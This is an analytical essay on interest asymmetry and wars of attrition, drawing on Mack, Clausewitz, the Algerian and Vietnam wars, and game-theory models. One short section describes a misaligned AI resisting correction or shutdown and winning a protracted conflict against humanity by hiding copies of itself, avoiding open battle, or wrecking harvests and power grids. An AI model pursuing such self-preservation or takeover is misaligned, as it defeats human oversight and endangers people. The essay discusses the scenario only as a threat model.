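# Interest asymmetry: when long wars exhaust the stronger side, and whether a misaligned AI could exhaust humanity

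## What is interest asymmetry, and why does it matter in a long war?

Interest asymmetry is a difference in what the two sides of a war stand to lose. One side may be fighting for its survival while the other is fighting for a colony, an ally or its reputation. Political scientists use the idea to explain why a much stronger country sometimes gives up a war that its army has not lost.

Mack (1975) raised the puzzle behind interest asymmetry in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. His main example is Indochina, the French colonial territory that is now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. France held it for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. The Vietnamese began a guerrilla war in 1946, and by 1954 France had conceded defeat despite having nearly 200,000 troops there. Within twenty years the United States had sent a force of 500,000 to Vietnam and withdrawn it too. By Mack's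 figures, an army more than thirty times the size of the old colonial garrison could not keep control of Vietnam.

Besides Indochina, Mack lists Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Morocco and Tunisia as places where local nationalists got what they wanted from industrial powers with overwhelmingly better armies. None of these movements could invade the country they were fighting, so none could defeat it outright. Mack argues that they succeeded because survival was at stake for the people under occupation but not for the occupier, which lost the political will to fight while its army still could. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, calls this the interest asymmetry thesis and thinks it fits some wars much better than others.

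Length matters because a war's losses and expenses grow every month while the value of what is at stake stays roughly the same. In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz argued that the value of a political goal determines how much a side will sacrifice for it and for how long. Once the sacrifice exceeds the goal's value, the side gives up the goal and makes peace. A side with a small stake reaches that point early, while a side with an enormous stake may never reach it. In a six-week war, neither side may come close, and the bigger army usually wins. Clausewitz's own example is Frederick the Great in the Seven Years' War, who was never strong enough to overthrow Austria. He conserved his resources until the powers allied against him found that they had sacrificed far more than they expected, and they made peace.

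### Strong sides, weak sides and insurgents

The strong side in a war is the one with far more material power (population, armed forces, industry) when the fighting begins, and the weak side is the one with far less. Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, and counts a side as strong if its product is at least ten times the other's. A country with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers therefore qualifies. For his statistics, he halves the strong side's product, since strong states tend to have commitments elsewhere, and lowers the threshold to five to one, which is equivalent. The labels apply only to a given pair of enemies. Italy in 1935 was weak next to Nazi Germany and strong next to Ethiopia. The labels also leave out skill, cleverness and resolve.

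The weak side is often an insurgency. The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012) defines insurgency as a protracted political and military struggle by irregular forces and illegal political organisations against "a constituted government or occupying power". Most insurgents rely on guerrilla warfare, in which small, lightly armed groups ambush and raid a stronger enemy and avoid decisive battle.

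That definition covers both occupying powers and governments, which are very different opponents because an occupier can withdraw to its own country and a government usually can't. The insurgents' goals also matter. In what the guide calls a resistance insurgency, the insurgents want an occupier to withdraw, and the occupier may lose little by doing so. Separatists want a region of the country, while revolutionaries want to replace the whole political order, which no government can grant and remain the government.

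Protracted war is a strategy in which the weaker side avoids decisive battle and prolongs the war until the enemy gives up or weakens. Its most famous theorist is Mao, who described it in *On Protracted War* (1938), lectures he gave at Yenan ten months into China's war against Japan. He expected three stages: a Japanese advance, a long and miserable stalemate in which guerrillas would gradually shrink the occupied areas, and finally a Chinese counter-offensive to the Yalu River.

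Mao pointed out that big countries often annex small ones, and that a struggle does not become protracted simply because a weak side faces a strong one. People sometimes misread him as saying that time is always on the side of the weak. He thought China could last because it was vast, Japan was short of manpower and materials, and he expected foreign help to grow. He also expected Japan's economy to fail under the strain and its soldiers' morale to collapse, which are two separate ways of losing a war.

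### Attrition of will and attrition of means

Clausewitz described an enemy's power of resistance as the product of two factors, the means available and the strength of the will, so reducing either to zero ends the resistance.

Attrition of will is the gradual loss of a side's political willingness to continue a war. Suppose a rich country of fifty million people keeps 20,000 soldiers on a distant island, and guerrillas there kill 300 of them a year. The country replaces those losses and could do so indefinitely, so its army stays the same size. But its voters care less about the island each year, and after eight years they elect a government that brings the soldiers home.

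Attrition of means is the wearing down of a side's ability to continue: its people, weapons, money and organisation. Suppose a small mountain republic has 40,000 fighters, every one of whom would rather die than surrender. It loses 8,000 a year and can recruit and arm only 3,000. At that rate it has no army left after eight years, however brave everyone was. (In practice the end would probably come sooner, since a shrinking force tends to lose faster.)

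Writers on strategy don't agree on the vocabulary. *Attrition and exhaustion*, a chapter from Oxford University Press, applies "attrition" to the physical capacity to fight and "exhaustion" to the willingness. RUSI's *The Attritional Art of War*, which draws lessons from the war in Ukraine, is also about physical means, specifically the industrial capacity to replace losses and enough territory to absorb a series of defeats. Clausewitz's phrase "wearing out" covers both the physical powers and the will.

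In real wars, a side usually loses the ability and the will to fight together. A blockade that closes factories also leaves families hungry, which may make them want peace. Still, we can ask whether a side that stopped fighting could have continued. The United States clearly could have continued in Vietnam. According to Mack, it had only about a quarter of one per cent of its population there at the peak of the ground war.

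Interest asymmetry directly affects a side's will to fight, but only indirectly affects its means. People with everything to lose may work harder, accept conscription and put up with rationing, which increases their means. But they can still run out of ammunition, so a long war could still defeat a side that would never choose to stop.

### Limited war and total war

A war is limited for a side that commits only part of its resources because its survival is not in question, and total for a side that believes it is fighting for survival and puts everything else second. The same war can be limited for one side and total for the other, which is how Mack describes the colonial wars and Vietnam. He writes that a side fighting a limited war will inevitably argue over "guns or butter", while a side fighting a total war automatically gives guns priority. Britain suspended elections and formed a coalition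 government when it faced Nazi Germany, but nobody in Washington could have proposed doing the same over Vietnam.

A war can be limited no matter how violent it is. The American war in Vietnam was a limited war for the United States, even though it involved napalm, defoliants and the bombing of civilian areas. Wars can also be limited to different degrees. Clausewitz saw wars of every degree of energy, from wars of extermination down to merely posting an army to watch the enemy. He put a "death struggle for political existence" at one end of the scale and a war that a shaky alliance fights out of disagreeable duty at the other.

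### Four meanings of "existential"

People call a stake existential when defeat would end something's existence. The word covers at least four kinds of loss, and arguments about long wars go wrong when its meaning shifts partway through.

The gravest stake in most wars is the survival of a people, which an enemy can end by killing its members or by scattering them until no community remains. A people can outlive its state, as the Poles did after Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795. A regime can also fall while both the state and the people survive, as in Portugal in 1974, when a coup brought down the dictatorship that had been fighting the African colonial wars Mack was writing about. The fourth stake is the survival of the human species. No war has ever ended it, so anything we can learn from history about existential stakes comes from the other three.

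These losses differ partly in whether the losers have a fallback. Mack says that European settlers in colonies such as Rhodesia had a "survival stake" in the outcome, and he expected them to fight harder than the mother country would. Yet he describes them as losing political and economic dominance, and many could also leave. He notes that many whites left Mozambique for Portugal and South Africa as independence approached. A ruler may be able to accept exile or an amnesty, and a people may be able to live under foreign rule, but humanity would have no such fallback if the survival of the species were at stake.

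The same war can also threaten different people with different losses. Mack observes that Communists very often led the resistance in Nazi-occupied Europe because surrender meant extermination for them. Most other people thought, at least until the war turned against Germany, that they had a better chance under occupation than in revolt.

Governments may call a war existential when it isn't, because voters and soldiers put up with more when they think the country's survival depends on it. Mack lists the usual claims (vital security interests, credibility, national prestige) and argues that their truth is irrelevant. In the long run, what matters is what opponents of the war believe is at stake and how much political strength they have.

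Leaders can also sincerely believe that a war is vital and be wrong. Arreguín-Toft gives the example of British leaders before the South African War of 1899–1902. They thought the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and the sea route on control of Cape Colony, so they decided they had to use force to resist the independence demands of two tiny inland republics. American leaders reasoned similarly about falling dominoes in Southeast Asia. Arreguín-Toft uses these cases to argue against Mack that if a great power can convince itself that a faraway war is vital, its strength is a poor guide to how much it will care. That seems right to me about the start of a war, but by the end of the two wars Mack cares about most, Algeria and Vietnam, the public no longer accepted that the war was vital.

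### Two patterns, and the AI case

Two patterns recur in these wars. In one, a distant power fights abroad, can withdraw without endangering its own existence, and eventually tires and leaves. France's war in Indochina is the classic example. In the other, a government fights insurgents on territory it regards as its own and cannot leave, and it keeps fighting until it defeats them, as in Sri Lanka and in Russia's second war in Chechnya.

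The second pattern suggests a general proposition that protracted war fails against defenders with existential stakes. This is far from obviously true, since some sides that were fighting for survival have lost. The proposition also combines two different conditions, being unable to leave and facing the end of one's existence. A government that loses a rebellious province loses part of its territory, but it may govern the rest for decades. If such governments still fight on to victory, something besides the threat of extinction must keep them fighting.

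The same two patterns appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI is an AI system, or a group of them, that pursues goals in conflict with human interests. It need not hate anybody. People could train a system imperfectly, so that it has goals they don't share and resists their attempts to correct it or switch it off. If that led to open conflict, the AI might well start out materially weaker, since humans would control the armies, power stations and chip factories, but it might also be much cleverer than its opponents.

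Some people argue that an AI in this position could win by avoiding open battle, keeping copies of itself hidden, making resistance a little harder every year, and waiting for people to tire and accept its terms. Others answer that humanity would fight to the end, because it has no other home to retreat to and defeat could mean extinction. They disagree about whether humanity is more like a distant power or a government fighting at home. Both arguments are mostly about people's will to fight, but an AI that could wreck harvests or power grids would not need people to choose to give up.

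## How does a weak side exhaust a distant power, according to Mack?

In his 1975 article, Mack asks why the stronger power withdraws. He assumes that the insurgents survive, since other writers had already explained at length how guerrillas avoid destruction. His argument starts with the insurgents' inability to invade the stronger power and ends with opponents of the war winning the political debate in Paris or Washington.

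Mack thought that three earlier writers had each noticed one difference between the two sides but missed how the differences fit together. By Mack's account, Katzenbach (1956), in *Time Space and Will*, read Mao as believing that countries with legislatures can't bear a war of attrition, either financially or psychologically. Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, considered each side's willingness to accept losses as well as its power. Kissinger (1969), in *The Vietnam Negotiations*, argued that the Americans were trying to wear down the enemy physically while the enemy was trying to exhaust them psychologically.

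### Why the distant power's war stays limited

In the nineteenth century, European armies conquered colonies easily because the local forces met them in open battle with worse weapons. Wars that ended quickly caused little trouble at home. Mack mentions two exceptions, the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, which were long and bitter and produced opposition in Britain. So the insurgents' first task is to avoid open battle, and for that they need somewhere to hide. They can hide among a friendly population, in a crowded city, or in forests and mountains like those along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south.

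Hiding doesn't get the enemy to leave, though. Even if the insurgents destroyed the whole foreign army in their country, the distant power would still have the material means to raise and send another. Mack's example is Dien Bien Phu, the French fortified camp that the Vietnamese captured in May 1954. Only 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina fought there, and the United States was paying for most of the war. France had the means to replace the men, but Mack says the defeat destroyed the government's political ability to do so.

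Polling suggests that little of that ability was left to destroy. In February 1954, before the siege began, 60 per cent of the French wanted to negotiate an end to the war even if it meant recognising Vietnam's independence, according to surveys republished by the French polling institute Ifop (2014). The battle may still have ended the war sooner.

Because the insurgents can't invade the distant power, the war also stays limited for that power. Its people won't accept full mobilisation, and at first nobody thinks it is necessary because everyone expects to win easily. That is why the United States sent such a tiny share of its population to Vietnam, even at the peak. The war then has to compete for money, people and attention with everything else the government does.

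On the insurgents' side, occupation gives rival groups a common enemy, and Mack suspects that in some places repression created national unity where little had existed before. Such unity requires people to believe that resistance is a real alternative to surrender and to see the occupier as a threat to all of them. In Malaysia, he notes, a deep divide between the Chinese insurgents and the Malays prevented a common front.

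### How costs turn into quarrels

A war's direct costs are the soldiers it kills and the equipment and money it uses up. A rich industrial country can bear a lot of these costs. Mack argues that they matter strategically only when they turn into indirect costs, meaning psychological and political damage at home.

As the war grows, the government raises taxes or drafts young men, and prices rise. The army gets money that could have gone to public welfare. People who lose out ask what they are getting in return. If an enemy were about to invade, the answer would be obvious and most people would accept the sacrifice. In a limited war, they may not get a satisfying answer. Some groups will still support the war, from conviction or because they make munitions, so the country divides.

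The division then becomes a problem in its own right. Mack writes that time is a resource in politics, and a bitter argument over a war can crowd out everything else a government hoped to do. A finance minister might have no objection to the war but be unable to get a budget passed because every debate turns into a debate about the war. After a few years, the minister may want it over as much as the protesters do.

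Mack thinks the balance between factions shifts until leaders have no choice but to concede. He rejects two more familiar explanations, that the whole population slowly tires at the same rate and that leaders come to see the war as wrong. A country could therefore lose its will, in his sense, while a large minority still wanted to fight.

The insurgents have to remain visibly undefeated and keep inflicting losses on the distant power. Kissinger's maxim that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose" covers only part of this. Guerrillas who hid in the hills for twenty years without attacking anyone would be undefeated, but they would give the distant power no reason to leave.

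Ideally, the insurgents provoke the enemy into sending more troops. Mack takes from Mao and the Vietnamese general Giap the idea that an occupying army faces a dilemma. If it spreads out to hold territory, its units are weak enough to attack, and if it concentrates, it leaves other areas unguarded. A much larger army would solve the problem but increase the burden at home. Bringing soldiers home would calm opponents of the war but make the military position worse. Mack concludes that these opponents help the insurgents whatever their own politics, and that governments are "objectively correct" when they say so.

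### Algeria

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt against French rule in Algeria on 1 November 1954. France legally treated Algeria as part of its own territory, divided into departments, and about a million Europeans lived there. Within days, François Mitterrand, then interior minister, said that "the only negotiation is war". Seven and a half years later, President de Gaulle had granted all of the rebels' original demands and made further concessions.

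Mack thinks that early French repression helped the FLN by turning the Muslim population against France. The concessions France offered were too small and came too late, because the rebels had already raised their demands. France eventually had 400,000 troops in Algeria. According to *Histoire de la guerre d'Algérie*, nearly two million soldiers, most of the young men of a generation, crossed the Mediterranean between 1955 and 1962.

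The French army was winning in Algeria. In the Battle of Algiers, General Massu destroyed the FLN's network in the capital with methods that included widespread torture. Along the borders, the French built electrified and mined fences to cut the rebels off from outside help. According to Chemins de mémoire's *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, a French government history page, rebel acts of violence fell by 25 per cent in 1957 while rebel losses doubled, from 16,500 to 33,000. The rebels were also losing more weapons than they captured and imported. Mack says the rebels never regained the military initiative, yet France gave up within about four years.

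Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l'évolution de l'opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2014) republishes surveys of French opinion during the war, which fit Mack's argument well in one respect. As early as April 1956, before the Battle of Algiers, 48 per cent of people said they would refuse to pay higher taxes to restore peace in Algeria, and only 34 per cent would accept them. Sending most conscripts there was opposed by 48 per cent and supported by 37 per cent. During 1957, when the army was doing very well, the share with confidence in the government's handling of Algeria fell from 39 per cent in March to 26 per cent in September.

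But the polls don't show a steady decline in the will to fight. Ifop asked people to choose between Algerian independence and using every available military means to crush the revolt:

| Date | Independence | Crush the revolt |
|---|---|---|
| April 1956 | 39% | 39% |
| July 1956 | 45% | 23% |
| July 1957 | 38% | 36% |

Support for force clearly recovered between the second poll and the third, although the wording changed a little between polls, so small differences mean nothing. Military success may have made the war more popular for a while, even as people lost faith in the politicians running it. The recovery didn't last. In August 1958, 41 per cent thought France would have to grant independence and 36 per cent were against it. By the spring of 1961, according to Ifop's *Accords d'Evian* (2012), three quarters of the French favoured talks with the FLN. In the referendum of April 1962,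 90.7 per cent of valid votes in France approved the Evian agreements, which ended the war and opened the way to independence.

Support for keeping Algeria as a set of French departments also fell in these surveys, from 49 per cent in February 1956 to 34 per cent in March 1957, and this change matters at least as much. A government can withdraw more easily from an overseas possession than from part of its own country. France at first spoke of Algeria as part of its home territory, but by the end of the war it behaved like a distant power. This was possible because Algeria lay across the sea and someone in Lyon could live much as before without it.

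The war brought down six prime ministers and the Fourth Republic. France also suffered 25,000 to 30,000 military deaths, according to Small Wars Journal.

It's less clear that de Gaulle had no choice. Éduscol's *Guerre d'Algérie*, a guide for French teachers, quotes the historian Julian Jackson's view that de Gaulle's real achievement was convincing the public to accept independence and to believe he controlled the process. In December 1962, 36 per cent of people told Ifop that without him the war would still be going on. Mack's account seems right about the direction of French politics, but a different president might have taken several more years to reach the same outcome.

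### Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam planned to kill enemy soldiers until North Vietnam found its losses unacceptable. Kissinger thought this plan failed partly because Americans fighting thousands of miles from home would tolerate far fewer deaths than the North Vietnamese would on Vietnamese soil. The ratio of enemy to American dead was therefore irrelevant, even when the army counted correctly. The Americans were also fighting in the wrong places. About 80 per cent of their forces were in areas with less than 4 per cent of the population, while the guerrillas worked in the villages.

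In November 1967, the American commander, General Westmoreland, told Congress that the United States was winning. On 17 January 1968, President Johnson said that 67 per cent of South Vietnamese lived in relatively secure areas. At the end of that month, the communists launched the Tet offensive, attacking towns and cities across South Vietnam. They occupied about twenty provincial capitals, nearly all for only a few days.

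Kissinger calls Tet an American victory in strictly military terms. Viet Cong casualties were very high, and guerrillas and organisers who had lived in hiding came into the open, where American forces could attack them. But he and Mack both treat it as the turning point of the war. Kissinger focuses mostly on the Vietnamese villagers, who learned that the Americans and their allies couldn't protect even the provincial capitals, while Mack focuses on American voters and politicians. Johnson decided not to run again, and for the first time Washington refused an army request for more troops, this time for 200,000. Kissinger likewise writes that after Tet the existing strategy couldn't succeed within a time, or with a number of troops, that the American people would accept.

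The timing of the opposition also supports Mack, whose argument implies that doubts should follow escalation. According to The Wilson Quarterly, few people in Congress, the press or the universities doubted the importance of South Vietnam until late 1965, after Johnson had started bombing the North and sent 184,000 troops to the South. Early in 1965, Time reported that Mao had told the journalist Edgar Snow, "The Americans will tire." By 19 January 1969, the day before his inauguration, Richard Nixon wanted the South Vietnamese to understand that American public opinion was in a "highly critical condition", according to a memorandum in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume VI*.

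Still, the United States took five years after Tet to sign a peace agreement. Kissinger's article suggests one reason. He argued that, whatever Vietnam had been worth in 1961, sending 500,000 Americans there had made it important, because other countries would now judge American promises by what happened. The stake therefore isn't always fixed as costs rise. A government can raise it by fighting, at least in its leaders' eyes, and so keep going well past the point at which the original prize stopped being worth it. Mack gives us reason to think a distant power will probably leave if the costs continue, but he doesn't show how soon, and people in Vietnam lived under bombing in the meantime.

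### Soldiers and moral protest

The same reasoning applies inside the army. Mack thinks conscripts and even professionals are less willing to risk death when their country's survival isn't in question. He points out that American soldiers fought well in the Second World War, while the last years in Vietnam brought mutinies, desertion, widespread drug addiction and the murder of officers who were too keen on dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to withdraw from Vietnam before morale collapsed completely.

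He goes further and says that it's impossible to explain the collapse without considering the type of war. That's a bit strong, because the US withdrawal that began in 1969 probably caused some of the collapse. Few soldiers want to be the last to die in a war their government has decided to leave. But this partly supports Mack, since bad morale and withdrawal would then reinforce each other. French conscripts faced a similar question about what they were fighting for. In September 1960, opponents of the Algerian war published the Manifesto of the 121 on the right to refuse military service, according to the chronology from CVCE, a research centre on European history.

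Mack also thinks that people question the methods of a war much less when they believe they're fighting for survival. British bombers deliberately terrorised the working-class districts of German cities during the Second World War, and he says this caused no moral outrage in Britain. (He overstates this, since Bishop George Bell condemned the bombing in the House of Lords in 1944, though Bell had few allies.) But American bombing, napalm and herbicides in Vietnam caused enormous protest. The weaker side in a limited war also gets some sympathy as the underdog.

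Mack says that moral objections to torture in Algiers helped set off opposition in France, but that the main cause was the burden the war placed on the French themselves. Most French people had no more sympathy for the FLN than most Americans had for the Viet Cong.

### Can a dictatorship avoid the problem?

Mack takes seriously the objection that a dictatorship might do better in a long war because voters can't punish it. The powers that lost in Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Palestine and Indonesia were all democracies, while the Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. A closed regime can ban protest and hide its casualties. Even a democracy can do some of this, as when the American bombing of Laos attracted much less controversy than the bombing of Vietnam because the press couldn't enter the battle zones.

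Mack has two answers. The first is that the Soviet cases ended too quickly for attrition to begin, and the Soviet Union had a great deal at stake in them. It had suffered two invasions from the west within living memory, and it feared that national independence in one satellite state would spread to the others and eventually to itself. The second is that leaders in dictatorships also fight over resources, and a long war gives them reason to do so even when the public has no say.

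Mack's example was Portugal, which he wrote about before the coup of April 1974. The dictatorship had been fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau for more than a decade. Ordinary Portuguese couldn't protest as Americans did, though thousands emigrated to richer European countries. Within the elite, younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and knew this required ending the wars, while traditionalists still believed in Portuguese Africa. Portugal also relied on its NATO allies for weapons, and some of them were getting uncomfortable.

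The regime fell, as Mack's argument suggests it would, but army officers brought it down rather than the technocrats. Many of the officers had served in Africa, so Mack's remarks on military morale proved a better guide than his remarks on the European Community. The Soviet Union later fought its own long war in Afghanistan, from 1979 to 1989, which an essay in Small Wars Journal treats alongside Vietnam as a great power's failure in a limited war. Repression probably gives a government more time, but it seems unlikely to remove the problem.

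### Settlers who break away

Portugal was the weakest colonial power but kept its colonies the longest. Mack's explanation is partly economic. Britain and France could grant independence and still keep their investments and trade, because their companies were strong enough to stay. Foreign companies increasingly dominated the economies of Portugal's colonies, so Portugal would lose its economic benefits if it gave up political control.

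The other part of the explanation is the European settlers, who resist any withdrawal because their survival is at stake. Mack calls them ultra-loyal until they think the mother country is about to desert them. Then they may try to break away and rule the territory alone. The Europeans in Algeria tried this and failed because de Gaulle's government acted against them. White Rhodesians declared independence from Britain in 1965. Britain protested but didn't send troops.

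If the break succeeds, Mack says, the conflict stops being asymmetric in his sense. Both sides now live in the territory, and neither can win without the other losing power. The settlers only have to decide how to fight, and almost nothing restrains their use of force. He put Rhodesia, South Africa and Israel in this class and thought the nationalist movements there faced an extremely hard task.

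This is the first version of the idea that exhausting an opponent doesn't work when the opponent is fighting for survival. It's incomplete, because Mack compares willingness to fight and says little about ability. Settlers who break with the mother country lose its soldiers and its money. Rhodesia had fewer than 300,000 white people. They might never have chosen to stop fighting, but they could still run short of men or supplies. White rule ended in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994.

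### A framework and two forecasts

Mack says plainly that he is offering a framework for studying these wars and has no model to test. He thought there were too few cases for statistics and that terms such as "interest" and "faction" were too vague to measure. He also complained that researchers threw very different wars into one dataset, where the effects of each type cancelled out. (Arreguín-Toft later tested the argument statistically anyway.)

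Because Mack's argument is modest, it can fit any result unless we measure the strong side's interests before we know who won. If the strong side leaves, Mack can say that its interests were limited, and if it stays, he can say that they were greater than they looked.

Mack sometimes claims too much. He ends by claiming that internal dissent was behind every case in which an outside power had to withdraw from such a war, but a few pages earlier he says that the critical factor in Indonesia was an American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Dutch. He admits that his framework includes no general account of pressure from other countries, so at least one of his own cases falls partly outside it.

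His forecasts are a better test because he made them before he could know the outcomes. In a conclusion he added in 1974, he wrote that Portugal would withdraw from Africa and Britain from Northern Ireland, and that only the timing and manner were still undecided.

Guinea-Bissau was independent of Portugal by the end of 1974, and Mozambique and Angola followed in 1975. Mack's prediction wasn't very risky by the time he made it, since the dictatorship had already fallen and the new leader, General Spínola, had given up on winning. But Spínola still wanted to keep the colonies within the Portuguese nation, and Mack was right that neither the settlers nor the liberation movements would accept that. He deserves more credit for identifying the divisions inside the regime before the coup.

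In 1974, Mack saw several campaigns for British withdrawal from Northern Ireland attracting support in England, a British government that had run out of ideas, and an undefeated Irish Republican Army (IRA) that could escalate when it wanted to. He thought the campaign to leave was certain to grow. But Britain stayed, though the IRA fought on for another two decades, and the 1998 settlement left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as most of its people wanted that.

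There are a few plausible reasons why he was wrong. One is that the burden on Britain didn't keep growing. The conflict killed nearly 500 people in 1972 but only about a hundred a year by the late 1970s, which a government in London could bear, terrible as it was for Northern Ireland. The IRA remained undefeated, but it didn't put enough pressure on Britain to change British politics. Another reason is that most people in Northern Ireland wanted to remain British, so Britain was less of a foreign occupier than France had been in Indochina.

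Mack's own argument about settlers points to a third. He expected the Protestant majority to try to break away if Britain prepared to leave, and he thought they would probably succeed. But British ministers could see the same danger, and a civil war a few miles across the sea would have been a good reason to stay. Mack compared the burden of staying with Britain's small stake, but he gave too little attention to the consequences of leaving, which might have been worse for Britain than keeping soldiers in Belfast for another twenty years.

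## What changes in theory when the stronger side is fighting for survival?

Biologists and economists have studied a formal model that fits Mack's argument fairly well, a game called the war of attrition. Two sides compete for one prize, and both suffer losses every month until one concedes. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) introduced the game to explain how animals settle disputes by display, without injuring each other, when the one that continues longer wins. Economists later applied it to strikes, price wars and lobbying.

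### Staying power

Let V be the value a side places on the prize and c its monthly cost of fighting. The side's staying power is V divided by c, the number of months it can fight before its total cost exceeds the prize's value. Suppose a distant power values a colony at 10 units and fighting for it costs 1 unit a month. The insurgents value independence at 100 units, and fighting costs them 5 a month. The distant power reaches its limit after ten months and the insurgents after twenty, so the insurgents win even though the war costs them five times as much.

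If the stronger side is instead a home government that expects defeat to destroy it, its army costs the same as the distant power's, but its stake is 1,000.

| Side | Stake (V) | Cost per month (c) | Staying power (V/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant power | 10 | 1 | 10 months |
| Insurgents | 100 | 5 | 20 months |
| Home government | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 months |

The insurgents would have to fight for more than eighty years to outlast this government. They could instead try to raise the government's costs, but they would have to raise them more than fiftyfold for it to give up before they did.

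Money and lives already lost can't be recovered, so a government in month ten should compare the prize only with the losses still to come, and that comparison is the same as it was in month one. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) points out that a distant power that knew it would quit in month ten would do better to quit immediately. It would lose the same colony but avoid ten months of fighting. Staying power is therefore a reasonable guide to who ought to win, but if both sides can see the numbers, it's hard to say why they fight at all.

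### Why the side that cares more may quit sooner

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. This game has too many equilibria for theorists to predict who will win. In one, the insurgents plan to fight forever and the distant power leaves at once. In another, the roles are reversed. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out the full set for unequal sides and found that there is often a continuum of further equilibria in which both sides fight for a while and quit at random times.

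Maynard Smith had a good argument for random quitting. If every animal displayed for exactly five minutes, one that displayed for slightly longer would always win. If they all displayed for hours, an animal that left immediately would do better. The only stable pattern he found was a random one, with many short contests and a few very long ones. He thought experiments on Siamese fighting fish agreed with this rather well. The fish's contests vary greatly in length, and the eventual loser behaves much like the winner until close to the end.

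When the sides are unequal, each has to quit at a rate that leaves its opponent indifferent between leaving now and fighting on. The distant power loses 1 a month by fighting and stands to win 10, so it breaks even if the insurgents quit at a rate of 0.10 a month. The insurgents lose 5 a month and stand to win 100, so they break even if the distant power quits at a rate of 0.05 a month. Each side's rate of quitting is therefore its opponent's c divided by its opponent's V.

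This means the insurgents, who have twice the staying power, quit twice as fast and win only a third of the time. The strong side does much worse if it is fighting for survival and its stake rises to 1,000. Its own quitting rate stays at 0.05, because that depends only on the insurgents' numbers. But the insurgents' rate falls to 0.001, because a strong side with so much to gain will keep fighting for even a small chance that they quit. Its share of wins therefore falls from two thirds to about 2 per cent.

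Hardly anyone believes this as a prediction. Levin calls a milder example "a bit odd". The sides are indifferent about when to quit, so they have no reason of their own to quit at these particular rates, which are just the ones needed to maintain the equilibrium.

### Adding a few fanatics

One solution is to assume a small chance that either side is irrational. In Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1986), *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, this can be enough to leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker side concedes immediately. The "weaker" side here can be the more impatient one, even if it has the stronger army.

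Levin works through a version in which some players never quit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that such fanatics lead the distant power, and the same chance that they lead the insurgents. Every month a side keeps fighting, its opponent grows more suspicious that it will never stop. A reasonable side that became certain of this would quit at once, because it would gain nothing by waiting.

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul show why both sides must become certain at the same moment that the other will never quit. Suppose the distant power became certain of this in month 46, while the insurgents still thought the distant power might quit. A reasonable distant power would then give up in month 46. Reasonable insurgents would foresee this, so none of them would quit in month 45. That would end the steady rate of quitting that had led the distant power to suspect the remaining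 insurgents would never give up.

At the rates above, all the reasonable insurgents would quit within about 46 months, but the reasonable leaders of the distant power would take about 92. The dates can match only if the distant power is very likely to concede on the first day, with a probability that is 90 per cent in this example and approaches 100 per cent as fanatics become rarer. If the insurgents instead face a home government whose stake is 1,000, they concede on the first day with a probability of about 99 per cent. The side with less staying power now nearly always loses, as common sense suggests.

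Usually neither side knows exactly how much the other cares. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) found that the side that seems likely to care less gives up almost at once, even if it really cares more. Each side therefore has a strong incentive to look as though it is fighting for survival. Merely saying so isn't convincing, because any side can say it. Maynard Smith noted that if animals could settle a contest by announcing how long they would continue, the only sensible announcement would be "forever". A government with no other country to retreat to doesn't depend on announcements, because the insurgents can check this for themselves.

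All of this applies only to the very start of a war. Agastya and McAfee's *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (2006), which cites Mack, objects that the old paradox returns once the war is under way. If the distant power doesn't leave on the first day, the insurgents again quit twice as fast as it does. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* uses much the same pattern to explain real wars. In his model, the militarily weaker side may concede at the outset, but if it fights, the stronger side makes concessions faster. He thinks this is how North Vietnam and the Taliban got their way without a clear military victory. He estimates that in a quarter of wars, one side has ten times the military capacity of the other.

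Agastya and McAfee seem to have the stronger argument. Under the same mechanism, a home government with a staying power of 1,000 months would quit fifty times as fast as insurgents with a staying power of 20 months. Losing sides that care little do tend to leave, but the mechanism can't explain why if it also makes the sides that care most leave.

Their own model is more like a tug of war. The sides fight a series of battles, choose how much effort to put into each, and win by pushing the front to the enemy's end. When the defenders of a colony would do anything to avoid defeat, the colonial power has to win almost instantly or it loses. But a lighter burden of fighting favours the colonial power, and the predicted winner ultimately depends on whether that burden is light enough relative to the defenders'. A stronger side that also faced extinction would have both the defenders' desperation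 to avoid defeat and a lighter burden of fighting.

### When neither side will concede

In the models so far, a war ends only when one side gives up. *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* (Asako, 2015) adds the possibility that the weak side is destroyed. The strong side can't be defeated, but each month there is a fixed chance that the weak side will be. The strong side gains from fighting on if that chance multiplied by its stake is greater than its monthly cost. In other words, it should continue if the expected time to destroy the weak side is shorter than its own staying power.

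Suppose the monthly chance is 3 per cent, so that victory takes 33 months on average. A distant power with a staying power of ten months shouldn't wait for it. The home government, with 1,000 months, should wait even if the chance were only a little over 0.1 per cent. Asako proves, without assuming any fanatics, that the game in this situation has just one outcome, in which the weak side gives in immediately because it has no hope of winning.

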